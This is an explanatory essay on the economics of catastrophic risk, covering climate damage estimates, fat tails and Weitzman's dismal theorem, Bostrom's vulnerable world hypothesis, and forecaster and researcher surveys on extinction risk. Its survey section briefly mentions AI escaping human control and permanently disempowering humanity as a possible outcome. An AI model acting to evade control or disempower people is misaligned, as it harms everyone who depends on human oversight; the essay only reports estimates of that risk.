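Climate damage would have to reach 77% of income to cancel all the gains of the next 74 years at 2% growth, or 67% at 1.5% growth. Most published estimates are far below both, so on these figures a growing economy with serious warming still ends up richer than one that stays at today's income. If warming has already slowed growth, recent growth rates include some of the damage, so subtracting the full loss counts part of it twice.

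None of this makes the emissions worthwhile. Halving income in 2100 is equivalent to cutting growth from 2% to about 1% a year for three-quarters of a century. People 2.2 times richer than their great-grandparents would still have lost half the income they could have had. The table also treats growth and warming as independent, but growth has so far come with emissions. How far growth can be separated from emissions affects the judgement on the economic system as a whole.

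Extra consumption adds less welfare as people get richer, which makes the loss look smaller. With gamma at 1, a 50% loss removes 47% of the welfare that growth would have added by 2100. With gamma at 2, it removes 30%, because a person whose income has already doubled gains less from doubling it again. But this calculation uses the average income for everyone, and losses among the poor count for more for the same reason.

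### What the average hides

If a poor country shared in the 2% growth but lost 80% of its output to warming, its people would be about 13% poorer in 2100 than today, even if the world as a whole were twice as rich. Bilal and Känzig find larger losses in warm and low-income countries, though they call the comparison noisy. When Kotz and colleagues revised their work, the gap between poor and rich regions widened. This is partly why the total in dollars fell, since a poor region that loses a fifth of its income loses few dollars. Adding up losses in dollars therefore gives the least weight to the poorest people.

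Small island states account for very little of world output. According to a UNEP report described by Health Policy Watch, another 5–10 centimetres of sea-level rise, which researchers expect by 2050, would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific, and on some low-lying islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun". Bringing warming back down to 1.5°C later in the century would not restore extinct species or land lost to the sea.

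Economic output is also a poor measure of deaths. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates that warming would cause about 83 million extra deaths by 2100, or roughly a million a year, if emissions caused more than 4°C of warming, which is more than current policies imply. The fall in child mortality since 1800 saves about 50 million lives a year, so on this estimate climate deaths would offset only a small part of that gain. However, the people who die would mostly not be those who gained most from burning the fuel, and we can't judge whether that is acceptable from a world total.

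It is also uncertain whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth rate. Bilal and Känzig assume that each degree has a lasting effect on the level. If warming instead cut growth from 2% to 1.5% a year, output would be 30% lower after 74 years and 63% lower after 200. The loss would keep growing even after temperatures stopped rising, for instance because poorer societies invested less in research. The two cases are hard to distinguish statistically over a few decades, but over centuries the difference could matter more than the choice between 3% and 20%.

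### Tipping points and the chance of extinction

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in the climate system keeps going by itself. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* and put the most likely thresholds for several such changes at about 1.5°C of warming. These included the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the death of tropical coral reefs and the abrupt thaw of some frozen ground. Their best estimate for the collapse of the Atlantic currents that help keep northern Europe mild was 4°C, with a possible range of 1.4°C to 8°C.

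The ice sheets would take centuries or millennia to melt, so passing their thresholds in 2050 would barely affect income in 2100, but it would commit later generations to metres of sea-level rise. Dietz and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, estimated that tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with a one-in-ten chance that they more than double it. Those figures cover only the effects that economists had managed to model.

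Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes. They worry less about a single lethal effect than about several harms acting together. Crop failures, for example, might set off migration and wars, and leave societies less able to cope with a pandemic. About 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. With high emissions and rapid population growth, that number could reach two billion by 2070, some of them in politically fragile countries with nuclear weapons or dangerous laboratories. Kemp and colleagues do not claim that collapse is likely, but they want scientists to study how it could happen.

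Critics reply that climate research already pays too much attention to extremes. Pielke argues in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* that tens of thousands of papers relied on a very high emissions scenario that now looks implausible. Both complaints can be correct, because many of those papers modelled the physical effects of extreme warming but few assessed whether governments and food supplies would survive it. Lower emissions make the hottest outcomes less likely but don't rule them out, since the climate may respond more strongly than expected.

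Estimates of the chance of extinction are personal judgements. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next century at about one in 1,000. Halstead (2022), in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above one in 100,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Ord also counts a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. Humans live in climates from the Arctic to the Sahara, so it is hard to describe how 3°C or even 6°C of warming would kill everyone. Warming could more plausibly cause extinction by helping to bring about wars or other disasters, but neither Ord nor Halstead can draw on data about those. According to LPE Project, the economist Martin Weitzman thought the chance of annihilation was small but fundamentally unknown, and argued that it could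 outweigh everything else in the calculation.

### AI's electricity use

AI adds to emissions through the electricity data centres use. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. The IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*, which Asianet Newsable covered in November 2026, projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 and attributes about three-quarters of the increase, or roughly 390 terawatt-hours, to AI facilities. At about 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, close to the recent world average, generating that electricity would emit about 175 million tonnes a year, or 0.3% of current greenhouse gas emissions. The local effect can be much larger where data centres strain the grid or keep gas plants running.

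The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, such as software that runs factories and power grids more efficiently, could cut emissions in 2035 by around 1.4 billion tonnes. That is about 5% of the energy-related total and eight times the extra emissions calculated here. But the IEA saw no sign of adoption on this scale, and cheaper energy services may lead people to use more of them. Electricity demand from AI is already growing, while the savings depend on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make. If AI speeds up economic growth without making energy cleaner, it could add many times more emissions than data centres do. If it makes clean energy much cheaper, the savings could be just as large.

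## How much weight the worst outcomes should get

An average can depend mostly on events so rare that few people ever see one. Suppose small floods cost a village $1,000 every year, and each year there is also a one-in-1,000 chance of a flood that does $10 million of damage. The average cost is $11,000 a year, and ten-elevenths of it comes from the large flood. A villager who kept records for 50 years would have a 95% chance of never seeing that flood and so estimating the average at $1,000. Estimates of climate damage have a similar weakness, because economists base them on small temperature changes that have already happened.

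### Thin tails and fat tails

A tail is thin if extreme outcomes become rarer so quickly that they barely affect the average, and fat if they become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average. Under a bell curve, which has thin tails, each further step from the middle cuts the probability by a larger factor than the one before, while in a typical fat tail each step cuts it by a smaller factor than the one before.

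A disaster could halve the world's consumption once, twice or many times over. With gamma at 2, each further halving does twice as much harm as the last, because people who are already poor suffer more from losing half of what remains. If the first halving reduces welfare by 1 unit, the second reduces it by a further 2 and the third by a further 4. The table uses invented probabilities. In the fat-tailed case, the chance of a given number of halvings is 10% divided by the fourth power of that number.

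| Halvings | Consumption left | Total harm | Chance (thin tail) | Chance × harm | Chance (fat tail) | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.003 | 1 in 160 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7 | 1 in a million | 0.000007 | 1 in 810 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 63 | 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> | almost 0 | 1 in 12,960 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,023 | 1 in 10<sup>55</sup> | almost 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.010 |
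| 20 | 0.0001% | 1,048,575 | 1 in 10<sup>210</sup> | almost 0 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.66 |

With the thin tail, these products add up to an average harm of 0.103 however many halvings we include. With the fat tail, the products shrink until the sixth halving and then grow. The average is 0.17 if we stop at ten halvings, 1.9 at 20 and more than 300 at 30, and it keeps growing without limit. An analyst who checked only the first six rows of a full table would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the rest could be ignored.

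The result also depends on gamma. With gamma at 1, every halving does the same harm, about 0.69 units, and the same fat tail gives an average of only 0.08.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave a reason to expect fat tails whenever people have to learn about a danger from limited evidence. His argument, which he called the dismal theorem, starts with consumption growth over roughly the next two centuries, after climate damage. Suppose this growth follows a bell curve, and analysts know the middle of the curve but have to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations, such as the findings of past studies. Extreme outcomes seldom appear in small samples, so analysts learn very little about them, even when they learn a good deal about ordinary ones.

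An analyst who acknowledges uncertainty about the spread will average over every spread that might fit the evidence. A few of these spreads are very wide, and they account for most of the probability of an extreme outcome. The resulting curve, Student's t-distribution, looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. Under a bell curve with a known spread, the chance of a fall six times that spread is about one in a billion. If the analyst has to estimate the spread from only ten observations, the chance is about one in 15,000. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

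If gamma is above 1, the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Each further halving of consumption multiplies the harm by a fixed factor but reduces the probability by a smaller and smaller proportion, so the harm eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected loss is infinite. The theorem itself is about how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future, and that amount is infinite for any gamma above zero.

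Nobody would give up everything to make the world slightly safer, so Weitzman adds a floor, a level of consumption at which people die and below which nothing gets worse. He derives it from how people trade money against their own risk of death. If a life is worth about 100 times a year's consumption, then with gamma at 2 the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. Civilisation is presumably worth more, and if it is worth ten times as much per person, the floor is about 0.1%.

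This makes the answer finite but heavily dependent on the floor. The formula implies that, to remove a 0.5% chance of ruin, people should be willing to give up 33% of their consumption if the floor is 1%, 83% if it is 0.1%, and 98% if it is 0.01%. No experiment or market price can show which floor is right. Enough evidence about the spread would eventually settle the answer for a fixed floor, but a low enough floor can make the expected loss arbitrarily large however much evidence there is.

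### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, whose climate models were one of Weitzman's targets, replied within months. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He set out two of them in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The distribution's tail has to be fat enough, and people have to regard near-zero consumption as infinitely bad.

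The second condition leads to absurd choices. Suppose that an asteroid might end all consumption and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Someone with an unlimited aversion to zero consumption would pay, even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros. Societies accept tiny chances of ruin when removing them is too expensive, and a rule against doing so would prohibit most ordinary activities.

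On the first condition, Nordhaus examined how fat the tail of past economic disasters was, using data for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods and by more than half in 1.1%. Larger falls were enough rarer than smaller ones that gamma would have to be at least 4 for the result to be infinite, which Nordhaus considers higher than people normally show. But national collapses are a doubtful guide to a global one. Liberia, which accounts for the most extreme cases, could still trade with and receive aid from countries that were not collapsing.

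The two economists also disagreed about how much the climate could warm. Weitzman had combined 22 studies into an admittedly crude estimate that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10°C. Nordhaus objected that averaging the extreme results of separate studies exaggerates the chance of extreme warming, since combining independent evidence should lower it. He also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that a doubling would cause at most about 12°C of warming.

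Perhaps the most useful objection is that the theorem does not include policy. A huge expected loss matters to a decision only if the decision can change it. For example, if no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect how much to spend on stopping the others.

### Weitzman's answer

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) did not defend the infinity as a literal result. Economists can remove it by adding a floor or cutting off the tail, but their answer depends on exactly where they put the floor or the cut. Nordhaus's own climate model used a gamma of 2 and the same kind of welfare formula he criticised for giving extreme results. On the tail of warming, Weitzman thought the 22 studies differed more in their methods than in their data, and he found even a 2% chance of such extreme warming disturbing.

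The damage function raises the same difficulty, because it is largely an assumption at high temperatures. Weitzman compares the usual formula, based on the square of the warming, with one that rises more steeply at high temperatures. If both give a loss of 3% at 3°C, the usual formula gives a loss of 58% at 20°C and the steeper one gives 74%.

Weitzman then compares the dispute to advice about fire insurance. If one expert tells a homeowner that insurance is unnecessary and an equally credible expert recommends full cover, the homeowner should not flip a coin, because one mistake would be much worse than the other. This is persuasive at even odds, but the same reasoning applies at much lower odds. In the table's example, someone who gave the fat tail only a 1% chance, and allowed for up to 30 halvings, would still get an average harm of about 3, some 30 times the thin-tailed figure. If any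 small doubt is enough to settle the question, the decision depends on who imagines the worst disaster.

Nordhaus warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless possible disasters. Weitzman called this rhetorical excess and counted only about half a dozen threats comparable to climate change, among them pandemics, biotechnology, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. Each might deserve its own rough analysis. Weitzman thought climate change especially worrying, but that ranking relied partly on intuition and is now more than 15 years old.

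One practical test suggests that the tail matters but doesn't make other assumptions irrelevant. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, reports that the economist Simon Dietz ran a climate model with fat tails and capped the possible loss at 99% of consumption. If emissions continued unchecked, a tonne of carbon dioxide did $445 of harm on average with a pure time preference of 0.1% and gamma at 1, and $346 with 1.5% and gamma at 3. These choices made a substantial difference, although Weitzman had suggested that the tail could make arguments about discounting secondary. In the first case, the middle 90% of outcomes ran from $21 to $1,862, a range far wider than the gap between the two averages.

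### Which assumption produces the result

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted the objections by the assumption they attack and found only one kind convincing.

Some critics had pointed out that an infinite value for the first unit saved does not mean people should save everything. Once they have saved something for the future, nobody can fall to zero, so a finite amount of saving is best. Millner replies that this requires a way to pass wealth to the future with certainty. Cutting emissions only improves the odds, because the carbon dioxide already in the air leaves some chance of disaster. If gamma is above 1.5, the expected loss is infinite under every policy, given a standard damage function and a forecast of warming with a fat tail that policy cannot thin.

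Other critics deny that the tail is fat. The more strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, the longer it takes to warm fully, so there may be a physical limit to the temperature at any given date. Millner accepts this, but notes that consumption would fall to zero at some finite temperature, surely before the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. With gamma at 1 or more, any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite, even without a fat tail. Millner is more sympathetic to doubts about the theorem's statistics. Weitzman assumes that analysts start out favoring no particular scale of spread, but another standard way of representing ignorance produces a thin tail.

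The objection that holds up is to the welfare formula. Economists keep gamma constant mainly because it makes the mathematics easy, and the theory of rational choice doesn't require it. In an alternative that Millner examines, gamma falls towards zero as consumption does, so even complete ruin does limited harm. The expected loss is then finite however fat the tail is, but it can still depend heavily on how bad ruin is. Moving one parameter from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of securing future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, although above 1 the parameter matters little.

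If the harm of ruin has a limit, some probabilities are too small to affect the choice between two policies. Millner concludes that the theorem then no longer matters for choosing policies. That conclusion seems too quick, because the higher the limit, the smaller a probability has to be before we can ignore it. If ruin is a million times worse than the cost of preventing it, a one-in-100,000 chance of ruin still justifies paying that cost.

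A government also cannot find the limit simply by asking people. Millner shows that total harm across a population can be infinite even if it is finite for each person, provided that a few people are extremely averse to risk. The standard formula also uses average consumption and ignores how many people are alive, although any disaster that cut consumption to almost nothing would kill most of them. Gamma does not determine how much those deaths matter, or how much it matters that later generations would never be born.

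### Several catastrophes at once

Nordhaus's "sea of anxiety" reflects a real problem, because the world has only one income to spend on preventing several possible disasters. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that governments cannot judge large risks one at a time. In their simplest example, each of two catastrophes will halve future consumption unless prevented. With gamma at 2, preventing either one is worth giving up 40% of present and future consumption. Each costs 35% to prevent, so both pass the usual cost-benefit test.

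Preventing either catastrophe alone is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%, yet people should prevent only one. Welfare is −5 if they do nothing, −4.62 if they prevent one and −4.73 if they prevent both. Paying to prevent the first leaves people poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts them more. Preventing both is worth 60% of consumption rather than 80%, and once people have prevented the first, preventing the second is worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than the 35% it costs. The second catastrophe also raises the value of preventing the first, which would be 33% instead of 40% if the second did not exist.

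Dealing with the worst danger first can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give an example in which preventing one catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while preventing either of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. A government that could prevent only one should choose the largest. But the best plan is to prevent the two smaller ones and accept the largest, because preventing both costs little more than preventing the largest and brings a greater benefit. Small risks also add up. If there are many, and preventing each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, people should prevent only 17 of them with gamma at 2, and only six with gamma at 4.

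Martin and Pindyck apply the method to seven dangers, using numbers they describe as rough. With gamma at 2, it is best to prevent a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With gamma at 4, it is best to prevent the climate catastrophe too, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. Martin and Pindyck give the climate catastrophe only a 0.4% chance a year but an average loss of 20% of consumption, and a high gamma gives more weight to rare, severe losses. Nordhaus thought a gamma of 4 unusually high, but Martin and Pindyck cite a normal range of 2 to 5 in economics and finance. With gamma at 1, each danger can be judged separately.

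These results don't contradict the dismal theorem, because Martin and Pindyck assume tails thin enough to keep every loss finite. Their method also covers projects that might bring large gains, such as basic research. Giving up growth to prevent one disaster therefore leaves less to spend on preventing others and on research that might make everyone richer.

### From caution to a halt

Weitzman describes the theorem as a strong form of the precautionary principle. Under the version Frank discusses, people should take cost-effective steps against plausible environmental catastrophes even when nobody knows how likely they are. It may seem to follow that technological progress should stop, and Weitzman asks whether following the theorem literally would "freeze all progress".

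A halt could also have disastrous outcomes. Bostrom raised two, the loss of new protective technologies and the risk of conflict. A government strong enough to enforce a halt everywhere might also make itself impossible to remove. Nobody knows the probability of these outcomes either, but under the principle that is no reason to ignore them. If both continuing and stopping have an infinite expected loss, comparing them does not show which is better. People who apply the principle only to new technology can get a clear answer only because they leave out the dangers of a halt.

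A finite floor makes it possible to compare the harm from a halt with the harm from ruin. Suppose a halt would leave people with half the consumption they would otherwise have. With gamma at 2 and the floor at 0.1%, the halt lowers welfare by 1 unit and ruin lowers it by 1,000. The halt is then worthwhile if it reduces the overall chance of ruin by more than about 0.1 percentage points, counting the new dangers it creates. With the floor at 1%, the reduction has to be more than about 1 point. If the halt raises the chance of ruin, it is a mistake with either floor. A fat tail therefore makes the decision more important, but it doesn't show whether halting or continuing is safer.

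The same problem affects narrower remedies. Weitzman notes that nuclear power, storing carbon in the ocean floor and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) all carry a worrying, if small, chance of extreme harm. Greenhouse gases are very hard to remove once they build up, but money spent on clean energy that proves unnecessary is also hard to recover.

### What caution can still justify

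The worst outcomes on the two sides need not be equally bad, and the case for caution is strongest when a measure reduces a serious danger at a limited cost without creating a comparable one. Homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and if there isn't one, they lose only the premium. Similarly, the worst likely result of funding a network of laboratories to watch for new diseases is wasted money. As a rough guide to what people already pay for protection, Weitzman notes that the United States spends about 3% of national income on a clean environment.

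Caution is also a reason to keep the ability to change course. Waiting to see how bad a danger becomes is sensible when people can undo the damage. Smog clears soon after people stop producing it, but Weitzman cites estimates that about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air remains after 100 years and 20% after 1,000. Similarly, a laboratory that postpones a dangerous experiment can still run it later, but it cannot recall a virus that has escaped. This argument supports a reversible delay better than a permanent ban, which may destroy skills and institutions that are hard to rebuild.

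Research into the worst cases is another form of insurance. Weitzman wanted economists to put less effort into refining estimates of likely warming and more into finding out how probable the extreme outcomes are and how to make them less probable in an emergency. Frank adds that economists who advise governments have a duty to report such uncertainty honestly, even if doing so makes their advice less precise.

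Martin and Pindyck's argument also applies to insurance. A government cannot approve every premium that looks reasonable by itself, because each one leaves people with less to spend on the next. Measures that reduce several dangers at once are therefore especially valuable. Disease surveillance, for example, helps against both natural and engineered pandemics.

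## Estimating the chance of catastrophe from advanced technology

Modern humans have survived for at least 200,000 years, which limits how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could have been. If that risk had been 1 in 14,000 throughout, their chance of lasting this long would have been only about one in a million, so the true rate was almost certainly lower. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this reasoning to limit the combined risk from all natural causes, including unidentified ones. A looser standard rules out any rate that would have given humans less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving. By that standard, the limit is 1 in 87,000 a year, or 1 in 870,000 if the record starts with the first members of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago. The last figure is the least secure, partly because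 several human species, such as the Neanderthals, died out in that time.

Only a species that has survived can estimate its extinction risk from its history, so a long history might just be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that allowing for this changes the limits on yearly risk by less than a factor of two in their simplest model. If the yearly risk had been very high, the few species lucky enough to develop science would have had to do so quickly, so their histories would be short. The limits fail only if science takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which the researchers consider implausible.

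A 1 in 870,000 chance per year of human extinction from natural causes adds up to about 0.009% between 2022 and 2100. Most forecasters put the total chance of extinction this century far higher, so nearly all of the risk they estimate comes from human activity. Their estimates of these newer dangers can't be checked against humanity's record of survival.

### An urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but, so far, no black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and points out that people cannot uninvent a technology.

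A long run of technologies that caused no catastrophe is weaker evidence of future safety than it may seem. If each new technology had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 37% chance of developing 1,000 of them without one. Later technologies may also be more dangerous than earlier ones, since a tool for redesigning viruses gives its owner more power than a plough does.

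In his main example, Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb could be made from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a bomb had been easy to make, Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and somebody else would have made the discovery anyway. Very few people want to destroy a city, but if one in a million did, that would be about 8,000 people today.

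Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from attacking, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at great personal sacrifice. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is lower than the one for existential catastrophe. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

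Cheap weapons are only one way that technology could lead to catastrophe. A technology could also give governments a strong reason to strike first, as would have happened if each Cold War power had been able to find and destroy all of the other's missile submarines. Small harms by millions of people, each acting for a small gain, could also add up to a catastrophe, as they might if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. A technology could also carry a danger that its inventors overlook. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that an atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere, and Bostrom considers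 it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation instead.

### Why the argument leads to surveillance

If a weapon is cheap enough and made from common materials such as glass and metal, most familiar remedies fail. A government cannot confiscate all of those materials, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. Reducing the number of willing attackers helps surprisingly little. Suppose that the number needed to devastate civilisation is between one and a million, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on). Halving the number of willing attackers then prevents disaster only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one, which happens in about 5% of cases.

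The remaining option is to catch attackers while they prepare. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. Domestic surveillance would do little about governments that have reasons to strike first, so Bostrom adds a global authority strong enough to restrain them. Both would have to exist before a dangerous discovery is made, because the discovery might spread within days, while building either could take many years.

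Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. He gives no overall verdict on whether to create them. He concludes only that the possibility of a black ball is a reason to do so, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is.

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, replies that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States carried out most of the human actions that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's. A world government would have to crush dissent to keep control for centuries, and it might suppress useful inventions that threatened its position.

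Such a state might not stop the danger either. It would need powerful AI to watch everyone and probably nuclear weapons to put down revolts, so it would develop some of the technologies people fear most. Tabarrok also doubts that a government able to solve a shared problem would do so. Existing states could end fossil fuel subsidies within their own borders, for example, but many keep them because the beneficiaries are well organised. Tabarrok does accept narrower international controls on particularly dangerous technologies.

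One reader objected that Tabarrok's essay overstates Bostrom's position, because Bostrom calls total surveillance necessary only if a particular kind of black ball appears, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release. The correction is fair, but if the surveillance system has to be ready before such a discovery, people would still have to accept its dangers without knowing whether they will ever need it.

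Whether surveillance is worthwhile depends on probabilities. Suppose it would remove four-fifths of the chance of devastation but bring a 10% chance of an equally bad tyranny. It would be worth having only if the original chance of devastation were above 12.5%. The urn metaphor gives no estimate of that chance. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones are. No such map exists, and a good one might also help people looking for weapons. For now, the only available estimates of the chance of devastation are people's judgements.

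### A tournament of forecasters

The most careful attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and biosecurity, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Clancy calls their forecasts the best anyone can feasibly produce.

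Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of specialists and superforecasters. The organisers next merged specialist groups with superforecaster groups, and finally showed each merged group what the others had concluded. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage. The organisers could not reward a correct forecast of extinction by 2100, so they rewarded accuracy on questions that would be resolved by 2024 or 2030, good written arguments, and correct predictions of what other participants would say.

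The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 3.62% | 8.14% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
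| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction is more than 100 times the upper limit on natural risk calculated from two million years of survival, and the specialists' 6% is more than 600 times. If either estimate is roughly right, asteroids and supervolcanoes account for only a small part of the extinction risk.

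The pathogen figures are the chances of a pandemic that kills at least 1% of humanity, not of extinction. A death toll of 1% would be about 80 million people, several times that of Covid-19, but civilisation would almost certainly survive it. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at only about 0.01%, which implies that perhaps one in 400 of these pandemics would end humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the worst engineered pandemics in a separate survey, because an open discussion might have suggested ways to cause one.

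The specialists put the chance of an engineered pandemic on this scale at 1.22% by 2030 and 8% by 2050. Their forecasts imply a hazard rate of about 0.35% a year between those dates, but only about 0.05% a year in the second half of the century. This pattern would fit a "time of perils", a temporary period of unusually high risk. The superforecasters' rate hardly falls, from about 0.06% to 0.05%. These calculations combine the medians of separate questions, so they may not describe what any one participant believed, and people often fail to raise their estimates enough when a question covers a longer period.

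The participants had months to persuade one another and could earn money by doing so. Few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

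The format may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Participants who commented on the announcement described written exchanges in which feedback took more than a week to arrive, and one of them had forgotten the subject by then. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them search for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

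### Surveys of people who work on AI

The most widely quoted figure for AI comes from a larger and much quicker exercise. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean was 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

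AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote its *FAQ* on the methods. The 2023 figures were still the standard comparison in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) set them beside the answers of 241 AI models. The models' 10% is not independent evidence, because the models were trained on text that includes people's arguments and estimates.

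Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 replied, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concerns that the survey was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts answers that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that people who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. This is a good reply to the charge that worried researchers distorted the result. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, that answer may not reflect much knowledge.

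The estimates also varied with the wording of the question. One group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause such an outcome for any reason. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that it would happen because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely.

People who work on preventing these risks give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question combined two very different outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

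People who think the danger is small seldom make a career of preventing it, so it is unsurprising that those who do give high estimates on average. Even an interest in the subject seems to go with much higher estimates. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, before the speakers had begun, their median estimate was about 50%.

Surveys that ask experts what worries them most suggest less alarm. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their greatest worry. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named a threat to human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272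 experts chose their three main concerns for 2025 to 2030, and only 27% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

These results are consistent with the median of 5%, since someone who sees a one-in-20 chance of extinction in the coming decades may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But the results show that headlines about what AI researchers fear depend heavily on which question the researchers were asked.

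### How the tournament's forecasts have done so far

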